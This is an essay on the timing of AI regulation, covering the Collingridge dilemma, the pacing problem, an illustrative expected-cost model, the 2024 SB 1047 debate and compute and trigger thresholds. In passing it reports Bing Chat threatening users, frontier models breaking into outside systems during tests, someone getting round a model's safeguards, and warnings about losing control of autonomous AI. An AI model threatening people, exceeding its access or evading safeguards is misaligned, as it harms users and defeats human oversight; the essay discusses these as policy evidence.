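The warnings about hacking and encryption came from companies that had already built the models. A rule passed in 2023 might have given governments more control, but nobody could have told them exactly which abilities it should cover, or when those abilities would arrive. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology, and that they seldom manage both at once. Change is easy in the early years, but people know too little about the effects to justify it. Genus and Stirling quote his conclusion in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

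Scholars call the first half of this dilemma the information problem and the second half the power problem. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause. The effects are now obvious, but change is hard because whole cities depend on cars.

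More research at the start would not fully solve the information problem, because many effects do not exist until a technology is widely used. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects emerge as people turn them into products and build them into the economy. This is also true of AI. Tests of a model could not show how much it would help beginners in a laboratory, so researchers had to watch beginners use it.

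### What makes a technology hard to change

Collingridge attributed the power problem mainly to entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling describe other obstacles he identified. Competing firms or countries may concentrate on improving one design and stop considering alternatives. Large projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations, are slow and expensive to correct.

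Experts can also protect a technology from criticism. In the 1930s, Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, worked for the leaded petrol industry. His findings determined the accepted limit for safe exposure, and that limit was wrong. The information problem can therefore last for decades if the people with the best access to evidence have a reason to play down the harm.

By these standards, an AI model on its developer's own machines is unusually easy to change. Anthropic, for example, suspended Fable 5 in June and restored it within weeks. A model with published weights is extremely hard to change.

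The industry is more entrenched than any one model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so fixing a fault after release can disrupt all of them. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), more than a billion people use conversational AI every week.

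Collingridge also noticed that investment can create the demand that seems to justify it. Energy planners built power stations to meet a generous forecast, consumers used the extra electricity, and the forecast appeared to have been right. Data centres could have the same effect. If companies build them for an expected AI boom and then cut prices to fill them, more businesses will come to depend on AI, even if their forecast was wrong.

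In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, Shen argues that rivalry between countries may worsen both halves of the dilemma. Governments restrict trade, investment and data in the name of national security. According to Shen, these restrictions constrain AI's development in advance and make it harder for regulators to learn from other countries' experience. Shen's main examples are the United States and the European Union, but the reasoning applies equally to China.

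### Keeping mistakes cheap to correct

Collingridge thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects would fail. He advised people to make "corrigible" decisions, in which mistakes can be discovered quickly and corrected at little cost. Many small power plants are more corrigible than a few huge ones because a mistake in one small plant affects less of the system. He accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive, since small plants lose the savings that come with size.

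Croy objects that nobody can know how much to spend on flexibility without making predictions. In 1908 people could not foresee air pollution from cars, so they could not estimate the cost of monitoring it. If mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money spent guarding against them is wasted. Croy also doubts that "keep your options open" means much, because every decision closes some options and opens others.

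But Croy thinks that people can usually predict the effects of a new technology to some degree. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. The next frontier model is more like the electric car, because governments can tell from earlier models that it will write software and probably find flaws in software written by others, even if they do not know how well.

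Croy's point about options is also weaker when applied to releasing a model. A developer can publish a model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published. Still, the United Nations panel notes that people can adapt published models to local needs and run them without sending sensitive data abroad, and they go without those benefits while the weights stay private.

### How the pacing problem differs

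Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, did much to establish the pacing problem as an idea. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book he co-edited, he blamed the problem on laws that assume technology will stay the same, and on legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower to adapt. Because this is a problem of relative speed, fast enough lawmaking would eliminate it, but would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma.

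Suppose that people get good evidence of a danger in month *k*, that a rule takes *r* months, and that month *e* is the last one in which a rule could still prevent serious harm. A government that waits for evidence will succeed only if

*k* + *r* < *e*

The pacing problem is that governments take too long to respond. Even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would be too late if a dangerous capability came to light only after the model could no longer be withdrawn. This would happen if a developer published a model's weights and somebody discovered a year later that the model could help to make a biological weapon.

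The dilemma can also arise when technology changes slowly. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and the United States did not finish banning it for ordinary cars until 1996. The industry disputed the evidence of harm for decades, and by the time the government acted, refineries and engines depended on lead.

The policy researcher Adam Thierer treats Collingridge's dilemma as largely a restatement of the pacing problem in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), on the Technology Liberation Front blog. He thinks the dilemma mainly adds more emphasis on social causes, such as how quickly people adopt new tools and come to expect better ones, and an implied remedy, which is to control technologies early. The two problems often occur together, but they need different remedies. Faster procedures reduce *r*, better testing brings *k*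 forward, and a limited release can postpone *e*.

In the simplest case, a rule can prevent the harm if it takes effect at any time before the harm would begin. Under the formula, warning time must then be longer than response time.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this difficulty the "evidence dilemma" in a report that grew out of the Bletchley summit and had more than 100 expert contributors. AI systems improve quickly, they write, but evidence about the risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

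Laws can become entrenched, just as technologies can. Some existing rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more compute when they run them, which these thresholds do not count.

The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jumped suddenly. It described two approaches that might help. One is to agree on safeguards that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, and the other is to require developers to produce evidence of safety before they release a model. The second approach puts the burden of proof on developers, who have to wait if they cannot show that a model is safe.

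The 2026 edition describes ways to manage risk under uncertainty, including using several layers of safeguards in case one fails and preparing society to recover from harm. It makes no policy recommendations, but Bengio and colleagues do warn that better evidence would not be enough, because companies would still face pressure to release models quickly and countries would still struggle to coordinate.

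Their report is itself an example of how evidence lags. It came out in February 2026 and used research published before December 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after the report's release.

The UN panel's 40 members described the dilemma in similar terms in their preliminary report, released on 1 July. This agreement is not independent confirmation, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the other report and co-chairs the panel. The panel is more optimistic than the other report about solving the dilemma, which it calls "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests testing models in realistic and changing environments, examining their inner workings for hidden dangerous behaviour, and monitoring them after release.

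The panel admits that each method has limits. Realistic tests are expensive, outside experts often lack the access they need to examine a model's workings, and developers cannot see how people use downloaded models. All three methods would also mainly provide evidence sooner. They would not speed up lawmaking or make a published model easier to withdraw, so they address the information problem much more than the power problem.

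Evidence about regulation is scarce too. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. A government may therefore wait even longer for proof that a rule works than for proof of danger.

The panel's mandate does not allow it to tell governments what to do. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave his own conclusion, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

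One way to ease the dilemma is to start with rules that produce evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended this in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested. They favoured protecting whistleblowers, collecting reports of harm and requiring companies to publish information about their models. They also argued that evidence should include simulations, forecasts and the history of other technologies, because a government that accepts only past harms as evidence cannot prevent a harm from happening the first time.

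*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that governments should regulate how companies study and report risks before deciding what the companies' models may do. Without such rules, waiting may not produce much evidence. If companies do not have to report incidents, a government will hear about few of them and may conclude that there is little to worry about.

### An illustrative calculation

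A small model shows how much the choice between acting and waiting depends on response time. The numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars or any other measure of cost. It makes four assumptions:

- A rule passed now costs 10 and prevents the harm.
- A dangerous capability arrives with probability 0.2.
- If it arrives and the government has waited, there is a probability *q* that warning time exceeds response time. A later rule then prevents the harm at a cost of 5.
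- If warning time is too short, the harm is 200.

The expected cost of waiting is then

0.2 × (5*q* + 200(1 − *q*))

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | 10 |
| Wait, with *q* = 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Wait, with *q* = 0.5 | 20.5 |
| Spend 2 on preparation that raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.9, then wait | 6.9 |

Waiting is expected to do less harm than acting now only if *q*, the chance that the government responds in time, is above about 0.77. The threshold is this high, even though the danger will probably never arrive, because a failure does 20 times as much harm as an early rule.

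People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about when to act because they have different opinions of the government. If *q* is 0.5, acting now has a lower expected loss than waiting whenever the dangerous capability has more than about a 10% chance of arriving. If *q* is 0.9, that chance has to be above 41%.

Preparation could mean hiring testers, drafting a law in advance or giving an agency emergency powers. In the example, it is better than either acting now or waiting unprepared, but only because it raises *q* above about 0.82. If spending 2 raised *q* only to 0.7, the total would be 14.7, which is better than waiting unprepared but worse than acting now.

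Collingridge would have rejected the whole calculation, because he thought people decide about new technologies in ignorance and cannot assign probabilities to outcomes. Nobody knows *q*, and an official could justify almost any policy by making up a figure. The model is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for choosing a policy.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model assumes the early rule works. Suppose instead that it fails to prevent the harm 30% of the time, perhaps because it covers the wrong AI models, and that nothing else stops the harm. Acting now would cost 10 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 200, or 22, which is slightly more than waiting with *q* at 0.5.

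Rules can also last longer than they should. A rule that costs 2 units a year costs 10 if the legislature repeals it after five years, but 40 if the legislature takes 20 years. Companies that have already paid to comply may even defend a bad rule because it keeps out new competitors.

Governments deciding whether to act should also count the benefits people lose when a rule delays a useful model. These benefits are easy to underestimate because a patient rarely knows that a delayed product would have caught a cancer earlier, whereas the victims of a cyberattack can complain to their representatives.

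Some rules are worth adopting early because they help governments learn. A duty to report incidents may prevent little harm by itself, but it can give a government earlier warning and so raise *q*. In the model, it works more like preparation than like the rule that costs 10.

The model also assumes that the harm is limited. If the harm were 2,000 instead of 200, waiting would be better only if *q* were above about 0.98, and for a harm of 20,000, *q* would have to be above about 0.998. Some people think the harm of human extinction should have no upper limit, in which case no realistic response time would be short enough.

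But the same reasoning would justify enormous spending to prevent any imaginable catastrophe, however unlikely. It is also inconclusive when acting carries a small risk of disaster too. For instance, a ban on developing hacking models might leave hospitals without the best tools for finding their own security flaws while a hostile government continued its research.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

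The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a simpler version of the timing problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to preserve a natural area, such as a redwood forest, or develop it. People can cut the forest down later if they preserve it now, but they cannot quickly restore it if they cut it down.

Suppose that logging a forest is worth 10, whether it happens this year or next. The standing forest is worth either 0 or 16, with equal probability, and people will learn which by next year. Logging now is better than committing to keep the forest, which is worth 8 on average. Waiting is better still, because people can then log the forest if it turns out to be worth 0 and keep it if it is worth 16. Waiting is worth 13 on average, 3 more than logging now.

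Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping a choice open until better information arrives has this extra value even for someone who does not mind taking risks. Their argument provides some of the justification that Croy found missing from Collingridge's advice about flexibility, but it requires the probabilities that Collingridge thought nobody could have.

Irreversibility can be a reason to delay either releasing an AI model or regulating it. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, which is a reason to wait while testers learn more. But a law can also be hard to reverse, which is a reason to delay legislation. The economist Robert Pindyck described the same conflict for environmental policy in 2000. Companies can't recover the money they spend complying with a rule that proves unnecessary, but some environmental damage is permanent if the rule comes too late.

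Whether to regulate early or late depends on which mistake is easier to undo. A legislature can amend a law, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI, although amending it may take a long time and companies will not recover what they have spent. Nobody can withdraw model weights that thousands of people have copied. This is a good reason for caution about publishing the weights of the most capable models, but a much weaker reason for caution about a hosted model that its developer can switch off.

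In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster through misuse. In their model, society learns about the danger over time, and if a disaster happens, some industries may be unable to go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as the danger comes to seem less likely.

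They also find that faster technological progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, because a disaster then does more harm to an economy that already depends on the technology. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they do not pay for all the damage. A single rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough, because some industries are riskier than others.

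That last result is harder to apply to frontier models, because a person who misuses one may not work in any regulated industry. The case for gradual adoption also depends on how people learn about the danger. If testers can find it before release, a slower release gives them more time. But if many abilities are discovered only after a million people have used a model, slower adoption will also delay some of the evidence.

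## Whether to act before the evidence is in

Governments can't know exactly which rules the next model will need if nobody knows what it will be able to do. Clifford took this ignorance as a reason for urgency, but others take it as a reason to wait. The case for acting now therefore also depends on the claim that waiting would be the worse mistake. That claim was central to a fierce debate in 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm that Governor Newsom later vetoed.

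### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the bill premature in *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024), an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. If models turned out to be dangerous, he argued, legislators could then write a bill that fitted the actual danger. The evidence would probably also move the federal government, which he thought better suited to the job than California. In his view, waiting would be too late only if three things were all true:

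- Models leap from being almost harmless to being able to cause a catastrophe, such as $500 million of damage.
- Nobody keeps those models under control, for example because a company publishes the weights or guards a closed model badly.
- Governments stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap believable. He doubted that the models would be uncontrolled, because the leading developers kept their weights private and could cut off users who misused a model. He was most confident that governments would not stay indifferent, since they had taken control of daily life within weeks during the pandemic. He thought the Defense Production Act would even let the U.S. government seize the developers' computers.

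The pandemic is an awkward example, because people were already dying when governments acted. Indifference is also too strict a condition, because a government can pay close attention and still be late if it takes a year to agree on a measure. A legislator can want protection from a catastrophe without thinking it likely. If each of Ball's three conditions had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. Ball answers that such numbers are hunches, and that hunches, including his own, do not justify an expensive public policy.

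In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) worry more about what happens to a bad law after it passes. They argue that companies reorganise themselves around a statute and some people come to depend on it, so it survives even if it works badly. Their example is California's flammability standard for furniture, which led manufacturers across the United States to use flame retardants that may be toxic. California adopted the standard in 1975 and did not replace it until 2013.

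Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the common law, the rules on negligence, defective products and defamation that judges adapt case by case. Courts do not have to predict anything, and lawsuits reveal what went wrong. Dickinson and Frazier admit that courts can be slow, but consider this a virtue when the alternative is to lock in a mistake.

A lawsuit for damages usually starts after somebody has been hurt, which is too late if the harm is an epidemic. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks may need narrow statutes that expire unless legislators renew them. Most of the dangers Clifford described to the committee are of this kind, so Dickinson and Frazier's argument mainly supports putting an expiry date on a frontier AI law. They doubt that legislators will do this, because voters reward visible action more than careful revision.

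Rules can also go out of date before they take effect. Leicht, in *A Moving Target* (2025), argues that this happened to the EU's AI Act twice, first when general-purpose models arrived and again when its thresholds for training compute stopped matching how developers improved their models. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would have had the same problem. Leicht also says that many thoughtful people in the field, if asked for an ideal policy, could name some good first steps but not a full programme.

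One way to act before a model's capabilities are known is to regulate companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers. Such a law would still apply to OpenAI if the company changed its training methods, but it could miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

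Leicht also concedes that a new method can change what models do overnight, so governments may not be sure that it deserves attention until it is too late. For this reason, Leicht supported transparency rules, which make sense whatever method developers use, and opposed a proposal to freeze state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

Acting early also has a political downside. Leicht warned in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that campaigners who describe dangers before they appear may not be believed later. Events in 2026 offer some evidence of this. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, played down the model by suggesting that the company had a "boy who cried wolf" problem (Ball, *Leviathan Waking*, 2026). Sacks was a political opponent of Anthropic and might have said so anyway, but the company's earlier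 warnings had given him a reason to dismiss one that was largely right.

### The case for acting early

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". The 25 researchers, who include two of the founders of modern AI, thought that society could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, and that companies under competitive pressure would not prevent this by themselves. The paper first appeared in 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024.

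Bengio and colleagues also based their case on the limits of testing. An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because a slightly different test or a later improvement may bring out an ability that testers missed. It is also unclear whether governments can hire enough experts quickly. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. A developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that its model will stay within agreed limits, with claims that evidence could refute. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do something similar. Bengio and colleagues thought sceptics could accept this rule, because a company with a weak model could easily show that the model was safe.

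Early preparation is easy to support, since a government that hires testers too soon wastes only some salaries. But requiring developers to prove that a model is safe is a restriction, and it could keep a useful model from millions of people if its developer had no good way to provide that proof.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that if people fix a list of safety requirements for future models too early, 95% of the compliance effort can easily go to items that hardly matter, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. He says Anthropic has seen this problem several times in its own voluntary safety policy. A company can rewrite such a policy far more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Amodei wants more regulation, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

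In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make a different case for acting early. They argue that demanding proof can prevent the proof from appearing. For example, Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, and it sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

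Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work and what they must record. A ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule for food companies, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to pass process rules at once. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering models and reporting incidents. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

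They also point out that tobacco and oil companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. They criticise a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy because five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. Readers should know about such ties, but evidence may still be lacking even when the people demanding it have a bad motive.

A better objection, from Dickinson and Frazier, is that reports are useless if officials cannot judge them. US agencies must write environmental impact statements for major projects. Each statement typically costs $250,000 to $2 million, and auditors found little information on whether the work is worth it. A frontier developer could easily afford that. The larger problem is that the government may have nobody with time to read the reports, so a reporting law needs a budget for staff.

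On 31 October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* asked governments to act within eighteen months. Contrary to Ball's claim that later rules would be better, the company warned that delay could produce "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing harm. It wanted developers to publish their safety policies and test results, with some way to check them and some incentive to make the policies strong.

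Anthropic already had a policy of this kind, so the law would have burdened it less than a rival without one. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it doesn't affect the argument about timing. A more relevant reply, from Ball's essay, is that AI research has stalled several times after periods of excitement. If it had stalled again in 2025, an eighteen-month deadline would have produced a law for models that were never built.

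### Preparing without restricting

Some writers want governments to act now but mostly leave developers alone. The mildest proposal is to pass laws that generate evidence, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended to California. Officials can often wait for a randomised trial in medicine, but they cannot set the same standard for AI, according to the report, because there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation yet. They have to use weaker evidence and arrange to collect more.

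This does not settle what a government should do once it has the evidence. Leicht adds that calling AI the riskiest technology in history and then asking only for paperwork is weak politics, because politicians who take up the issue want a solution to offer.

A more ambitious version is to make society harder to damage, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They reject calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to estimate it from. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and should prefer "no regret" policies, which help however AI turns out. Examples include early-warning systems, technical staff in government and better defences for software.

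The journalist Derek Thompson raised an objection close to Clifford's argument. He wrote that AI is abnormal because its risks emerge unexpectedly and even its developers do not know them, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that models with published weights are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a model gains a few months at most. To gain more, they say, governments would have to control what people can publish and research, and would keep having reasons to extend that control as new technologies appeared. They see unknown abilities as a reason to prepare for attacks from any source, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the customer used AI.

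But a few months can be valuable. Anthropic's partners used the time before similar models became widely available to repair their software. Defence may also be much harder in some fields than in others. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than hacking, because attackers have a strong advantage and the worst case could be far more harmful.

Resilience also needs a government capable of finding the money and coordinating thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government's record on this has been "underwhelming", and say that it will have to improve or be forced into more drastic measures. If step (4) of Clifford's argument is right, the drastic measures are more likely.

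In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate AI without yet regulating it much. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it, and that institutions take a long time to build. They therefore recommend that governments collect information, protect whistleblowers, write definitions that officials can update, and learn to test models before release. They say this would place only a negligible burden on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

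That is plausible for most of their list, but less so for compulsory testing, which they include as an option. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day delay uses up a quarter of it. A government may also use its new capacity badly, which Ball came to fear in 2026 as much as bad legislation.

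### The 2024 statements two years later

Ball and Anthropic both made claims in 2024 that events have since tested:

| Claim in 2024 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ball: governments would respond to evidence of danger | The president signed an order on frontier AI 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview |
| Ball: later rules would fit the danger better | A sudden export ban removed two models for 19 days, and Congress had passed no frontier AI law |
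| Ball: developers would control closed models | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but its models and OpenAI's broke into outside systems during tests |
| Anthropic: serious hacking risk could come within two to three years of late 2023 | Mythos Preview arrived after about two and a half years |
| Anthropic: serious biological risk could come in the same period | The evidence was still mixed |
| Anthropic: Congress might be too slow, so states should act as a backstop | California and New York passed laws |
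| Anthropic: delay could lead to hasty regulation | The export ban is a good candidate |

The ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best test of the disagreement about timing. The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing and stated that the testing section did not authorise compulsory licensing. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Officials then learned that someone had got round some of its safeguards and, according to Ball's *Leviathan Waking*, demanded that the company withdraw it. When Anthropic did not, the government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, according to AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026). The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Ball later said that Anthropic had about 90 minutes'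 notice, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026).

Ball was right that the government could turn quickly, but so far the evidence has not brought the better rules he expected. By his own account, the United States went within weeks from implausibly loose controls to incomprehensibly strict ones. Officials may have had secret reasons for the ban, and Ball says it is unclear how serious the weakness in Fable 5 was. But even a justified ban would have been easier to defend under a law that specified who could order it, on what evidence, and how the company could appeal. Congress could have written those procedures in 2024 without knowing anything about Mythos.

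Anthropic's forecast about hacking was good, and the eighteen months it had given governments to act would have ended on 30 April 2026, about three weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. It is harder to show that the laws it wanted made a difference. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but Anthropic was publishing safety policies and test results before the law required it to. Governments could also still respond after the eighteen months ended, so the deadline was less final than the company's language suggested.

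Both sides have since changed their positions. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball still described himself as a sceptic of regulation. He said he feared locking in "some suboptimal dynamic" and that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive" (Wiblin 2025, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*). Six months later, after the ban, he called for Congress to pass a technical law that would restrain both the industry and the government.

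This is a real change, but he has not conceded that California should have passed SB 1047. He says dangerous hacking abilities arrived about when he expected, and his new argument is mostly about protecting companies from arbitrary decisions. He has since agreed to join OpenAI, which would benefit from that protection.

Amodei now concedes part of Ball's original case. He says legislation in 2023 and 2024 had a high risk of creating pointless requirements and missing the main dangers, which is why Anthropic settled for transparency. He thinks the time to settle for transparency has passed. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism.

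### What the sides still disagree about

Few of these writers oppose disclosure rules or government testers, although Dickinson and Frazier are wary of any new statute. The harder question is whether a government should be able to stop a release before anyone has shown that the model causes serious harm. People's answers depend largely on how much warning they expect, how easily they think a bad rule can be undone, and how bad they think the worst outcome could be.

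Governments had a fairly long warning about AI's hacking abilities. Scores on hacking tests rose steeply for a year before Mythos Preview, and the first model that alarmed governments belonged to a company that reported it. This supports Ball, who expected 6 to 18 months of warning. But it is a single case, and the next warning could be shorter if AI speeds up its own development or if a less careful company is the first to develop a dangerous ability. Leicht acknowledges that the argument for waiting is weaker if abilities arrive in sudden jumps.

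How easily a rule can be undone depends on who made it. The export ban lasted less than three weeks, and California's furniture standard lasted 38 years. Quick presidential orders are easier to reverse than statutes, but they go through fewer checks, so they may need reversing more often. Rules that only require companies to disclose information do the least damage if they are mistaken, so someone can consistently support them and oppose a licensing law.

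The two sides disagree most about the worst outcome. Bengio and colleagues include human extinction among the possibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare this risk to that of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations resolved the question.

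The comparison supports more research, but it also shows why others are reluctant to wait. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, and watching the asteroid did not make it more dangerous. Nobody knows how much time there is with AI, and developers can get some of the evidence only by building more capable models.

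## Rules that do not depend on predicting capabilities

Even if nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, legislators can write rules around things they can observe, such as the size of a training run or a company's spending. They can also let officials update those rules without a new statute, require developers to report what they find, and build emergency services that work whatever the cause of the emergency. Some of these measures give a government better information without speeding up its response, and those that do speed it up still depend on somebody noticing the danger.

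### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

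Compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer knows how much it will use before anyone knows what the model can do. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second will reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A regulator who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can check the developer's figure without testing the model.

But compute is a poor guide to ability when developers improve their models in other ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI first released it in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but OpenAI almost certainly trained it with too little compute for SB 1047 to cover it.

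Reasoning models also perform better when people use more compute to run them, as the AI Security Institute's hacking tests showed. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count this extra compute, however long users let a model run.

Even the total compute used in training has become harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run that it had to restart, or the compute that another model used to write the training data. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce such data, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Neither covers the compute that customers use after training.

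A fixed threshold also covers too much as chips get cheaper, because models far behind the frontier eventually cross it and take up officials' time. The Commission can partly correct both kinds of error by changing the threshold or by placing a model below it under the same duties. But someone first has to notice what the model can do, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

Compute is better for choosing which models to examine than for measuring how dangerous they are. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. A badly placed threshold would lead the department to waste time on harmless models or miss some dangerous ones, but the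 department would not have to treat a model as dangerous just because it is large.

### Trigger rules

A trigger rule takes effect only when a stated event or test result occurs. Holden Karnofsky, a researcher on AI risk, called such rules "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In one of his examples, if a model can walk a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get that help.

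Legislators usually have to decide whether a danger is real and what to do about it at the same time. A trigger rule lets them decide on the response while the danger is still hypothetical and use a test to determine later whether it is real. The rule places little burden on companies whose models never reach the threshold. If a model does reach it, legislators have already debated and drafted the response, so the government could act in days instead of years.

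Companies adopted the idea before governments did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. In earlier policies, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but its February 2026 policy makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking measures that others can verify.

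That change was predictable, because a company has the most to lose from pausing when a competitor is close behind, and competition at the frontier is now very close. A law could solve this problem within one country by binding all its developers at once, but foreign developers could still continue.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law imposes restrictions after a bad test result, companies will avoid investigating their own models, and the public gets most of what it knows about those models from such investigations. Government testers could investigate instead, but they would need access during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to measure.

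The threshold may also be in the wrong place. Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed governments most, did not meet Anthropic's own threshold for withholding a model.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for. Because the draft makes them a condition for stopping a release, officials would have to estimate the harm from a model that almost nobody had used. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop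 a dangerous release than it is today.

### Regulating the company

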